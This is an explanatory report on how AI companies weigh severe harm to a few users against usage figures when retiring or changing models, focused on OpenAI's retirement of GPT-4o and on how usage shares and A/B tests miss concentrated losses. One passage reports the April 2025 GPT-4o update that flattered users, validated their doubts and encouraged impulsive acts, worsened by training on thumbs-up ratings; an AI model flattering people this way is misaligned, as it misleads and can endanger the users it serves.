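# How AI companies weigh severe harm to a few users against majority usage figures when they retire, change or restrict a model

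## How AI models are retired, changed and restricted

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each release several AI models a year and withdraw older ones. While a model is available, they also change how it behaves or limit who may use it. Anthropic has usually begun withdrawing Claude models about a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. For example, it released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and announced the model's withdrawal on 23 November 2026.

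When a company withdraws a model, most users move to the newer one and lose little, but a few lose something they cannot replace, such as a working method, a research baseline, an interface they can use despite a disability, or emotional support. If the company justifies this by citing how few people still use the old model, its figure counts both groups together.

### Models, snapshots and products

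A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and a computer uses them to turn one text into another. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that does not change while the company offers it. For example, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is one snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is a later one. Anthropic does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and it gives improved versions new names.

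Other names are pointers. On Anthropic's older models, a name without a date refers to the newest dated snapshot, so the model behind that name can behave differently in March and in June. This affects researchers most. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of the fast version of GPT-5 because published results are hard to reproduce if the model later changes.

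A product is a model plus everything a company builds around it: standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message, memory of past chats, tools and a menu of models. Chat apps, such as ChatGPT and the Claude app, are products in which a person types or talks to a model. An API is the interface through which software calls a model. A developer writes a model's name into a program, which keeps using that model until the company withdraws it. A person in a chat app picks a model from the menu or, more often, uses the company's default.

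A model is retired from a product or interface when nobody can use it there any longer, so one model can have several retirement dates. GitHub (2026) dropped Claude Sonnet 4 from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 6 May 2026, but Anthropic kept the model on its own API until 15 June. Amazon and Google, which also sell access to Claude models, set their own dates for the services they run. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but will keep two of its snapshots on the API until 14 January 2027. A model can therefore remain available to programmers after people who use only the app have lost access to it.

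### The stages of a model's life

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines four states: active, legacy, deprecated and retired. OpenAI now uses three: active, deprecated and shutdown. *Deprecations*, an earlier version of OpenAI's list, also had a "legacy" label.

| State | What it means | What a developer sees on the API | What a person sees in a chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The company offers the model and has announced no end | Requests work | The model is the default or stands in the menu |
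| Legacy | Updates have stopped and deprecation may follow | Requests work | The model may appear only after someone changes a setting |
| Deprecated | The company has announced the model's retirement | Requests work; an email or notice gives the end date and a suggested replacement | The model still answers, and the company may have posted an announcement |
| Retired, or shutdown | Access has ended | Requests fail | The name is gone from the menu, and old chats may continue on another model |

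According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, older "legacy" models appear in an organisation's ChatGPT menu only if its administrator turns them on.

Strictly, deprecation is the announced period before retirement, when the model still works but has an end date or is no longer recommended. Companies do not use the term consistently. GitHub's "deprecation date" for Claude Sonnet 4 was the day the model stopped working in Copilot. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude app also list Opus 4 and 4.1 as "deprecated" on 16 January 2026, the day Anthropic removed them from the app's menu. A deprecation date in an announcement can therefore mark either the start of the warning period or the end of access.

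The last row of the table doesn't show how users discover that a model has been retired, which matters for the people who lose most. A program that calls a retired Claude model gets an error, so its owner finds out at once. A person who opens an old ChatGPT conversation still gets an answer, but from another model. After GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued with GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, also moved to the nearest current model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. This is convenient for most users, but someone who relied on the old model's manner has to work out why a familiar conversation now reads differently.

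### Four kinds of decision

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe them as older models with "limited usage". By then, only paying users could access them, and only through the settings.

A company can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, spent on a question at its standard and light settings, after observing that users preferred faster responses. The update also accidentally shortened the time at the extended setting, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. For more than three weeks, people who chose extended, the longest of these three settings, got less reasoning than before under the same label.

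Routing means sending a user's message to a different model from the one the user selected. Since 2025 OpenAI has routed parts of ChatGPT conversations that show signs of acute distress to models it considers better at handling them, and ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. Anthropic routes requests from Claude Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8 when its automatic checks flag them as possible offensive hacking. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users see a notice and a label on the reply. They can turn switching off, in which case the conversation pauses when a request is flagged. The checks also flag some harmless requests. When Anthropic launched an earlier model with such checks, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that they were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, including false alarms.

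Finally, a company can restrict who may use a model, or for what. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A restriction can also apply to everyone temporarily. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, and restored it on 1 July. None of the published lifecycle states describes a temporarily suspended model.

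The four decisions affect a company's usage statistics differently. Before retiring a model, the company can at least count its users. A change under the same name may not show up at all, since everyone who selects GPT-5.2 still counts as a GPT-5.2 user whatever the model now does. With routing, the number of people who selected a model diverges from the number who got answers from it. People whom a restriction shuts out from the start are never counted. Low usage figures are therefore relevant to retirement but have very little bearing on the other three decisions.

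### Why companies retire models

Anthropic's main stated reason for retiring models is the expense of running many at once. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available "scales roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". This is plausible because a model can only answer promptly if its weights are already loaded in the memory of expensive chips, and that memory can't be used for another model at the same time. The company therefore has to keep some hardware ready for each model even when few people are using it. If the relation is linear, each extra model adds about the same cost, so a model with fewer users costs more per user.

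Anthropic's statement gives no dollar figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether keeping one more old model available would be a large burden or a small one. The company also presents the limit as current, and is exploring ways to keep some models available as the cost falls. Storing the weights without running them is much cheaper. Anthropic most wants the hardware for newer models, and tells developers that it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases".

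Staff time also limits how many models a company can maintain. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, it explained that retiring models lets it focus on improving the ones most people use. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*, a trade-press report, notes that each additional model in a consumer product needs user support, evaluation and safety monitoring, and makes the menu more cluttered. This is the outlet's interpretation, not OpenAI's account, but the point about safety fits how Anthropic works. Claude Opus 5.5 hands certain virology and toxicology questions over to Opus 5, which answers under lighter checks. Safeguards that differ by model in this way have to be tested and adjusted for each one, including those with few users.

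The remaining reason is simplicity. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced a long menu of models with GPT-5, a single system that chooses between models itself. In April 2026, it deprecated a batch of API snapshots, saying this would improve reliability and "make it easier for developers to choose the right models". It had given the same reasons for deprecating an earlier batch in September 2025, along with "declining usage".

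These reasons do not all require the same remedy. A company can tidy a menu by moving an old model into the settings, where the people who depend on it can still reach it with a few more clicks. Only full retirement frees the hardware. Claude Opus 4.1 left the Claude app in January 2026 but stayed on Anthropic's API until 5 August, so Anthropic kept paying to run it for more than six months. Removing it from the app therefore cannot have saved the whole cost of serving it. It is fair to ask which of the reasons applies when a company withdraws a model from its app but keeps it on the API.

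### The usual figures, and what they leave out

A company deciding whether to retire or change a model has a handful of standard product measures to hand:

- Usage share is the users who chose a model in some period, divided by all users counted in that period. For GPT-4o, shortly before it left ChatGPT, OpenAI gave 0.1% a day.
- Retention is the proportion of users who come back after a set time, such as a week or a month.
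- Ratings are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks that users give to answers, together with their choices when an app shows two answers side by side.
- An A/B test gives a new version to a small group of users, leaves others on the old one, and compares the two groups on measures like these.

Majority usage figures are good at showing what most people like, but they can mislead even about that. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o. The A/B test and most of the company's other checks looked favourable, but some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, and the company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded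 that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data it had newly used in training had probably made the flattery worse. This fault affected the model's behaviour in general, and a problem affecting only a small share of users would have been even harder to detect.

Concentrated harm is a loss that is severe for each person who bears it and falls on a small fraction of users. A usage share cannot measure it, because it counts how many people use a model and not how much each would lose. Two models may have the same tiny share, but users of one need an afternoon to adjust to a replacement, while retiring the other ends a series of experiments that no newer model can continue. Anthropic lists the second kind of loss, in which researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies, among the downsides of its retirements.

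Averages can also hide severe harm to a few users. A thumbs-down counts the same whether the answer was a little dull or the user could no longer work with the tool. An A/B test on a small slice of users may include hardly anyone from a rare group. Retention figures count a user who got bored and a user who lost the only interface they could operate as one departure each. OpenAI conceded part of this after the flattery episode, when it had 500 million weekly users, writing in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference".

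A bigger problem than preference is that the affected group, meaning the people for whom a given change is a serious loss, differs from the group who used the model. Some people who choose an old model every day do so from habit and would hardly notice a replacement. Others use it once a month for a task that nothing else does for them, so daily usage counts miss them on most days.

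## The retirement of GPT-4o, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. It remained the default for 451 days, longer than any model since the one ChatGPT launched with, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* by the independent researcher Yiwen Wu (2026). Many people therefore built habits around GPT-4o without choosing it. OpenAI withdrew it from the app twice. Protests led the company to reverse the first withdrawal within days, but not the second.

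### Removal and return, August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and simultaneously removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT, with no deprecation period. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the old models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5. Developers were unaffected because OpenAI did not remove the models from the API.

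Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes people whose workflows had broken from people who had grown fond of a model's persona and felt bereft. Some users had both problems. Willison quoted a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, "emotional nuance" and roleplay, and who found GPT-5 different enough in those areas to disrupt the work.

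Part of the anger came from a technical fault. GPT-5 was supposed to choose a suitable model for each question, but the system that did this failed on launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). The first day's complaints are therefore poor evidence of how many people were attached to GPT-4o in particular.

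On 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, its cheaper individual plan, and "will watch usage to determine how long to support it". On 12 August he announced that the model was back in the menu for all paying users, and added: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in The Verge's *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (2025) that OpenAI would want to tell people when and how it would retire GPT-4o, "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans". A few days later, Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that GPT-5's colder manner had driven the backlash.

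The reversal did not extend to free users, who lost GPT-4o permanently on 7 August without notice. Altman had also tied the model's future to its usage, which depends partly on who OpenAI allows to select the model and how easy OpenAI makes it to find.

### Six months of conditional access

In late September 2025, some subscribers noticed that OpenAI was routing emotional conversations to a different model even though they had selected GPT-4o. Turley confirmed this and said the switch happened message by message, so a single conversation could contain answers from more than one model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that users started a new petition asking OpenAI to stop substituting other models for GPT-4o.

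In November, OpenAI emailed developers that it would remove "chatgpt-4o-latest" from the API in mid-February 2026, which gave them about three months to move. This name pointed to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, not to the older fixed snapshots. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the date applied only to the API and the company had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Also in November, OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it would retire GPT-5 in three months, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). At the end of that month, ChatGPT subscribers therefore had an end date for GPT-5 but none for GPT-4o.

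### The announcement of January 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It gave a separate explanation only for GPT-4o.

OpenAI wrote that it had restored the model in August because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas, and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. It said it had used that feedback in building GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The improvements it listed were a better personality, stronger support for creative work and more settings, including a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It said it was announcing the retirement now because "these improvements are now in place" and most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, with "only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o ...". It accepted that losing the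 model would "feel frustrating for some users".

OpenAI's case depends more on the improvements than on the 0.1% figure. If GPT-5.2 gave these users what they had asked for in August, losing GPT-4o would not be a severe loss for them. But the announcement contains no evidence that people who still used GPT-4o found the newer models adequate. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December, so the people still choosing GPT-4o in late January could already have switched but had not. Some probably stayed out of habit, and others may have tried the replacement and gone back.

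### Who kept the model, and for how long

The 13 February date applied only to people who chose GPT-4o in the chat app. Free users had already lost it, and other customers kept some form of it for longer.

| Customers | What they could still use | End of access | Time after the announcement of 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT users | Nothing | 7 August 2025 | None |
| Chat subscribers | GPT-4o in the model menu | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
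| API developers using the chat version | chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 | 19 days, but with notice since November |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu customers | GPT-4o inside custom GPTs only | 3 April 2026 | 64 days |
| API developers using the last fixed snapshots | Versions from August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 350 days |

Developers had the most time to adjust and individual users had the least. This suggests that OpenAI planned for dependence it could easily recognise, such as a program that names a model or a custom GPT that a company has set up for its staff. A novelist who had spent a year working out how to draft chapters with GPT-4o might depend on it just as heavily, but to OpenAI that person looked like any other subscriber with a chat history.

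Much of this has an innocent explanation, because there are good reasons to give developers and businesses more time. A program stops working when its model is removed, whereas a chat continues with another model. A business may have to rewrite a custom GPT's instructions, test them and get the result approved before staff can use it. Developers also pay for each request, so even a few developers cover part of the cost of keeping a model running, while a chat subscriber pays the same monthly fee whichever model answers.

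OpenAI gave chat subscribers only 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement. It gave users of the same app three months' notice of GPT-5's retirement, which fell on the same day, so a longer notice period was possible in a chat app. Developers also got three months' notice about the chat version of GPT-4o, which ended four days later. The announcement does not explain the difference.

The API was also a weaker fallback than it looked. OpenAI told ChatGPT users that nothing was changing there "at this time", which was true of the fixed snapshots, but it had already scheduled the end of chatgpt-4o-latest. In March 2025, OpenAI had said it planned to bring the improvements in that version to a dated snapshot. Wu found that it had not done so as of August 2026, and that the newest fixed snapshot was still the one from 20 November 2024. A subscriber who learned to use the API after February would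 have reached an older GPT-4o than the one they had used in ChatGPT. Some users tried to build their own replacement by training a model on their own computers with GPT-4o's answers from the API, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### The case for OpenAI's decision

OpenAI's defenders can argue that most people want ChatGPT to choose the model for them. Turley told The Verge that users are "coming for a product, not a set of models", and that they had consistently asked for the app to make a suitable choice. Willison, who criticized how OpenAI handled the August change, agreed that the old model menu was bad. Many people had stayed on the default and so missed a year of progress. On this view, a company owes its users a product that keeps getting better at what they use it for, but not access to every past version.

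OpenAI can also point out that it restored GPT-4o within days of removing it in August, kept it for another six months and tried to build what people had missed into two successors. Altman had said from the beginning that continued support would depend on usage, so users had no reason to think the arrangement was permanent. By January nearly all of them had switched to other models, and work on an old model takes staff away from the models that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI also charged developers twice as much for text sent to GPT-4o as for text sent to GPT-5.1, and the same for text the models generated, according to VentureBeat's price comparison from November. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, but these give no sign that GPT-4o was cheaper to run.

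OpenAI did not mention safety among its reasons for retiring GPT-4o, but others raised it. In its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), the Tech Justice Law Project, which is involved in lawsuits against OpenAI, blamed GPT-4o for harming scores of people.

The most persuasive part of this case is the six months OpenAI spent on a replacement, because that work addressed the concerns of the people who objected in August, not just the majority who had never minded. The case would be stronger if OpenAI had asked those people whether the replacement worked and published what it found.

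### The objectors' case

The replacement did not satisfy the people who wanted to keep GPT-4o. They wanted the particular way of responding that they had come to know over months, whereas the new settings could only supply a friendlier tone. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a user who wrote that other models could say "I love you" but that only GPT-4o "made me feel it". The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* claims that the model worked as assistive technology for neurodivergent people. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a friendly chatbot could help some neurodivergent people practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts. She also thought the most attached users might grieve as they would for a friend.

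Objectors also disputed the usage figure. In a petition of 2 February, they argued that ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically for months, that anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back manually, and that free users could not choose it.

Objectors also proposed ways to deal with the cost of running GPT-4o. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes a user's post suggesting that OpenAI put the model behind a subscription of $10,000 a month and "see how bad people need it". Few people could pay that, and the suggestion may not have been entirely serious. But it distinguishes whether the model was worth running at the normal price from whether it was worth running at any price, which OpenAI's announcement did not do. Other objectors asked OpenAI to publish the weights, so that the company would not have to run the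 model at all. A campaigner who posts as BlueBeba complained in October 2026 that OpenAI treated GPT-4o as too outdated to offer but too valuable to release.

The contradiction that the objectors point to is smaller than it sounds, because an old model can still reveal methods that a company uses in its current ones, and a company cannot take weights back once it has published them. Their objection to the replacement is stronger. They knew better than OpenAI whether GPT-5.2 could do for them what GPT-4o had done, and many said it couldn't.

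### Complaints about the outcome and the process

Many objections were about losing GPT-4o, which its users wanted back. Others were about how OpenAI had retired it. A person can have either complaint without the other. Someone who thinks OpenAI was right to retire the model may still think that 15 days' notice was too short, and 90 days would not have much comforted someone who lost a valued companion. In Wu's sample of posts under the campaign's hashtag, 29% of those that gave a reason appealed to users' rights or to the legitimacy of the decision, and about a third of these gave no other reason.

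Complaints about how OpenAI handled the changes had been growing since August, when users lost GPT-4o "without warning, and with seemingly no recourse", as Platformer put it. Users then found that their chosen model was being switched during emotional conversations. OpenAI's public conduct made things worse. At the GPT-5 launch it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, and in November a member of its technical staff posted that he hoped the model would die soon, then later apologised. After the January announcement, a press release from the #keep4o community accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust" and of failing to give the "plenty of notice" that Altman had promised. It demanded a public apology and the model's return.

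There is no public evidence that the breach was calculated. The complaint about notice is much stronger. Altman never said how long "plenty" was, but Turley had offered the API as a comparison, and developers using the chat version of GPT-4o got about three months. By that standard, 15 days was too short. In OpenAI's favour, subscribers learned the date in advance this time and had two weeks to save their conversations and try other models.

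OpenAI could have met the complaint about process without keeping GPT-4o indefinitely. Three months' notice from 29 January would have run to the end of April. The company already planned to run the model for business customers' custom GPTs until 3 April, so it had to keep some of the hardware in use for most of that period. Keeping subscribers' access as well would have added some cost, but probably much less than restarting a model it had already shut down. Longer notice would not have met the complaint about the outcome, because users would still have lost a model they could not replace.

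### What OpenAI has said and done since

OpenAI has added very little to its January announcement. When Quiroz-Gutierrez asked about the protests, a spokesperson pointed to the existing blog post. On 6 February, the host of a live podcast told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not discuss the retirement directly, but said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more" and were "no longer an abstract concept".

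OpenAI went ahead with the retirement on 13 February. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside its offices in San Francisco, with hundreds of paper cranes and messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them. On 11 March, OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT. It had cited improvements in GPT-5.1 and one other model as grounds for retiring GPT-4o. Anyone who had moved to GPT-5.1 for its warmth had to move again less than four weeks after losing GPT-4o.

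The campaign's requests have become more modest over time. In late July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them while it decided. By 11 October, the main petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the API, which dates from April 2025, had 23,930 signatures. The petition of 2 February, which asks for the weights under a non-commercial research licence, had 472. The gap may mean that most supporters want the model back in a form they can open and use, although the older petition had also been open ten months longer. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's requests.

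OpenAI is also retiring the remaining versions of GPT-4o. The original snapshot, from May 2024, is due to close on 23 October 2026, and the last two snapshots are due to close in January 2027. OpenAI directs developers who use those two to a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after January 2027 through OpenAI's sales team, but the company has made no comparable offer to people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

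## Reading a usage share

When OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It did not say which users it had counted or how many there were. Depending on the answer, 0.1% could mean 50,000 people or 900,000.

### How many people 0.1% could be

The most natural reading is that one in every thousand people who used ChatGPT on a typical day chose GPT-4o. Converting this to a number of people requires the number of daily users, which OpenAI did not give. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote eleven days earlier in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that daily and weekly users were both at record levels, but gave no number for either. OpenAI does sometimes publish weekly totals, and its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users for late February.

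ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, so its average number of daily users was between about 129 million, if each person used it on only one day of the week, and 900 million, if everyone used it every day. That means 0.1% of daily users was between about 129,000 and 900,000 people.

A common estimate of the number of GPT-4o users is 800,000. AI Newspaper Today's *The #Keep4o Movement* calculated this as 0.1% of 800 million weekly users. This applies a daily share to a weekly count, so it is right only if all of ChatGPT's weekly users also use it daily, or roughly right if OpenAI divided one day's GPT-4o users by its weekly total. The wording of the announcement doesn't rule out the second possibility, but that would be an odd way to calculate a share.

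Quiroz-Gutierrez correctly used daily users as the denominator, an estimated 100 million, and arrived at about 100,000 people. That estimate is probably too low, because 100 million daily users can add up to at most 700 million weekly users.

| Who is in the total | Size of the total | 0.1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscribers only | 50 million | 50,000 |
| Daily users, as Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated them | 100 million | 100,000 |
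| Daily users, at the lowest average that 900 million a week allows | 129 million | 129,000 |
| Daily users, at an assumed middle value | 500 million | 500,000 |
| Weekly users, as AI Newspaper Today counted them | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Weekly users in February 2026 | 900 million | 900,000 |

### All users, or those who could choose

Free users had been unable to select GPT-4o since August 2025. If OpenAI calculated GPT-4o's usage share from all users, most of those users could not have chosen the model.

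A fairer denominator is the number of people who could choose GPT-4o. In February 2026, OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. If 129,000 people chose GPT-4o each day, they made up about 0.26% of consumer subscribers; 500,000 people would be 1%, and 900,000 would be 1.8%. Including business users lowers the range to between 0.22% and 1.5%.

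The true shares were probably higher. The 50 million includes subscribers who did not open the app on a given day. It also dates from a month after the announcement, and OpenAI was gaining subscribers at a record rate. It probably includes people on Go, a low-cost plan, who should be excluded if they could not select GPT-4o.

If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its subscribers, the number of people using GPT-4o each day would be much smaller, only about 50,000. This reading is less likely because the announcement refers simply to "users", but OpenAI could have removed the ambiguity by adding one number.

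Denominators also go out of date. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out that OpenAI's December 2026 total includes business plans, while February's 50 million did not. Dividing January's GPT-4o users by December's total gives less than half the share that February's total would give, for reasons unrelated to GPT-4o.

### A day, a week or a month

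The same daily share can correspond to different weekly shares. Suppose ChatGPT had 500 million daily users in January 2026, and 0.1% of them, or 500,000 people, chose GPT-4o on a typical day. If they were the same people every day, the model also had 500,000 weekly users, which is 0.06% of ChatGPT's 900 million. If each person used it on only one day a week, it had 3.5 million weekly users, or 0.39%.

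The range is wider still over a month. If each person used the model on one day in thirty, 500,000 users a day would add up to 15 million people. OpenAI reports weekly users, whereas most consumer apps report monthly ones. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect* suggests that many people may use ChatGPT some weeks and not others, so nearly a billion weekly users could mean two billion or more monthly ones.

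A daily share gives most weight to people with daily habits. It is reasonable to use it to estimate how much hardware a model needs, since the hardware has to handle each day's traffic, but it is a poor guide to how many people would miss the model. A company can easily check how far off the daily figure is by counting how many different people used the model over a day, a week, a month and a quarter. If the count keeps rising steeply as the period gets longer, many people use the model only occasionally, and the daily figure leaves most of them out.

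### How menus and routing lower the share

Most people use whichever model an app gives them. Within days after GPT-5 began choosing the model for users, the share who used reasoning models each day rose from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on Plus. Willison (2025), who quoted these figures from Sam Altman, noted how few people had used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o.

This inertia raised GPT-4o's share while it was the default and lowered it afterwards. Neither its high share before August 2025 nor its low share in January 2026 shows whether people were attached to it. Altman's figures also show that OpenAI can calculate a model's daily share separately for each plan, so it could have done this for GPT-4o.

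Small obstacles to reaching a model can together greatly reduce its usage share. For example, 2% of an app's users might pick an old model from a list shown to everyone. If the company limits the model to subscribers, who are one user in ten, the share falls to 0.2%. If it then moves the model into a settings page that half of those subscribers never find, the share falls to 0.1%, even though nobody has changed their mind about the model. If the company cites the 0.1% as a reason for retirement, it is citing a figure that partly results from its own earlier decisions.

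Each obstacle to using a model also changes who still uses it. People with a mild preference give up first, while those who depend on the model will search the settings or pay for a subscription if they can afford one. The remaining users are therefore likely to lose more, on average, than the original users would have. Hiding a model can cut its usage share by a factor of twenty while barely changing the number of people who would be severely harmed by losing it.

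Routing makes the count harder to interpret. If a company counts answers, each message it routes to another model directly lowers the old model's usage. OpenAI wrote of users "choosing" GPT-4o, which suggests that it counted selections. In that case, routing would have lowered the figure only indirectly, by giving people less reason to select a model that did not always answer. Wu found that 7.9% of the interpretable posts in the #keep4o campaign were mainly about routing and similar interventions. These posts show that the switching bothered people, but not how many stopped selecting GPT-4o because of it.

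A company already has the numbers to correct for most of this. It can report the model's share among people who could select it, along with its share just before the company last made it harder to reach.

### The example service

An average can obscure harm concentrated among a few users. In a hypothetical example, a service has 500 million daily users, and 500,000 of them (0.1%) choose an old model that the company is considering retiring. The table shows the effects in arbitrary units of welfare, where one unit is roughly an afternoon spent getting used to a replacement.

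| Group | People | Effect on each person | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-model users who adjust easily | 450,000 | −1 | −450,000 |
| Old-model users who must rebuild their way of working | 45,000 | −20 | −900,000 |
| Old-model users who lose something they cannot replace | 5,000 | −500 | −2,500,000 |
| Everyone else | 499,500,000 | +0.01 | +4,995,000 |
| All users | 500,000,000 | about +0.0023 on average | +1,145,000 |

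The gain of 0.01 represents the slightly better service that everyone else gets when the company moves staff and hardware to newer models. Each person gains a hundredth of an afternoon, or a couple of minutes, but the combined gains of 499.5 million people exceed the 3.85 million units that the old model's users lose. The average effect is positive and 99.9% of users are better off, so a dashboard that tracked welfare perfectly would show a small improvement.

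The 5,000 people in the third group are one in every 100,000 users, and they bear 65% of the total loss. Whether small gains to many people can make up for large losses to a few is an ethical question, and a company cannot answer it from the average. To consider the question at all, the company has to know that these 5,000 people exist.

The result is also fragile, because the average would be negative if everyone else gained 0.007 units instead of 0.01. No company can measure benefits this small with much confidence, so even someone who accepts adding up everyone's gains and losses should not rely heavily on the average being positive.

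### Why an A/B test misses the 5,000

Suppose the company first tests the retirement by removing the old model for one million randomly chosen users and comparing them with another million who keep it. One million is one five-hundredth of the service's users, so the test group will contain about 1,000 users of the old model and about ten of the 5,000 people who would lose most. By chance, it could easily contain anywhere from four to seventeen of those people.

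Ten people cannot noticeably change a measure calculated over a million users. Suppose that 80% of users normally return each week, and that ten who would have returned leave for good. Retention falls by 0.001 percentage points, while random differences between two groups of a million users are typically about 0.06 percentage points, nearly sixty times as large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of significance, the company would need about 25 billion people in each group.

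Measuring welfare directly would not solve the problem, because whether the company saw an improvement or a decline could depend on a handful of people nobody had identified. Each additional person from the worst-affected group lowers the test group's average by 0.0005 units. If the test group happened to contain fifteen of them, which would occur in about one test in twelve, the average effect would be slightly negative. With five, it would be about twice the true value.

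A harm can still occur among users even if a test finds no cases of it. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how common it could be. If the true rate of the harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* randomly chosen people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. So if nobody in the sample suffers the harm, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

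If a test on one million people finds no severe cases, 3/*n* is three in a million, which still allows for 1,500 severe cases across 500 million users. A test on 100,000 people that finds none allows for 15,000, three times as many as the example service has.

The rule also assumes that someone would notice any case. An A/B test that records only ratings and visits doesn't meet this condition. If the company would recognise only one severe case in ten, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*, and the million-person test is consistent with up to 15,000 cases.

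Samples designed to describe ordinary use have the same limitation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses a random 0.1% of new accounts to show how people's habits change after they sign up, which is large enough to show a general trend. A 0.1% sample of the example service would include 500,000 people, but only about five of the 5,000.

### Four remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to report results separately for subgroups, starting with the people who use the old model. In the example service, the 5,000 are 0.001% of all users but 1% of those who use the old model. If they all left, retention among old-model users would fall by one percentage point, which the company could detect with about 25,000 people in each comparison group instead of the 25 billion needed when measuring across all users.

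However, a test group of 25,000 old-model users would include about 250 of the people who stand to lose most, and the company would be taking the model away from them to find out whether that hurts them. The random test on a million people would harm about ten. It is better to ask old-model users first, and to experiment only if the company can restore access quickly.

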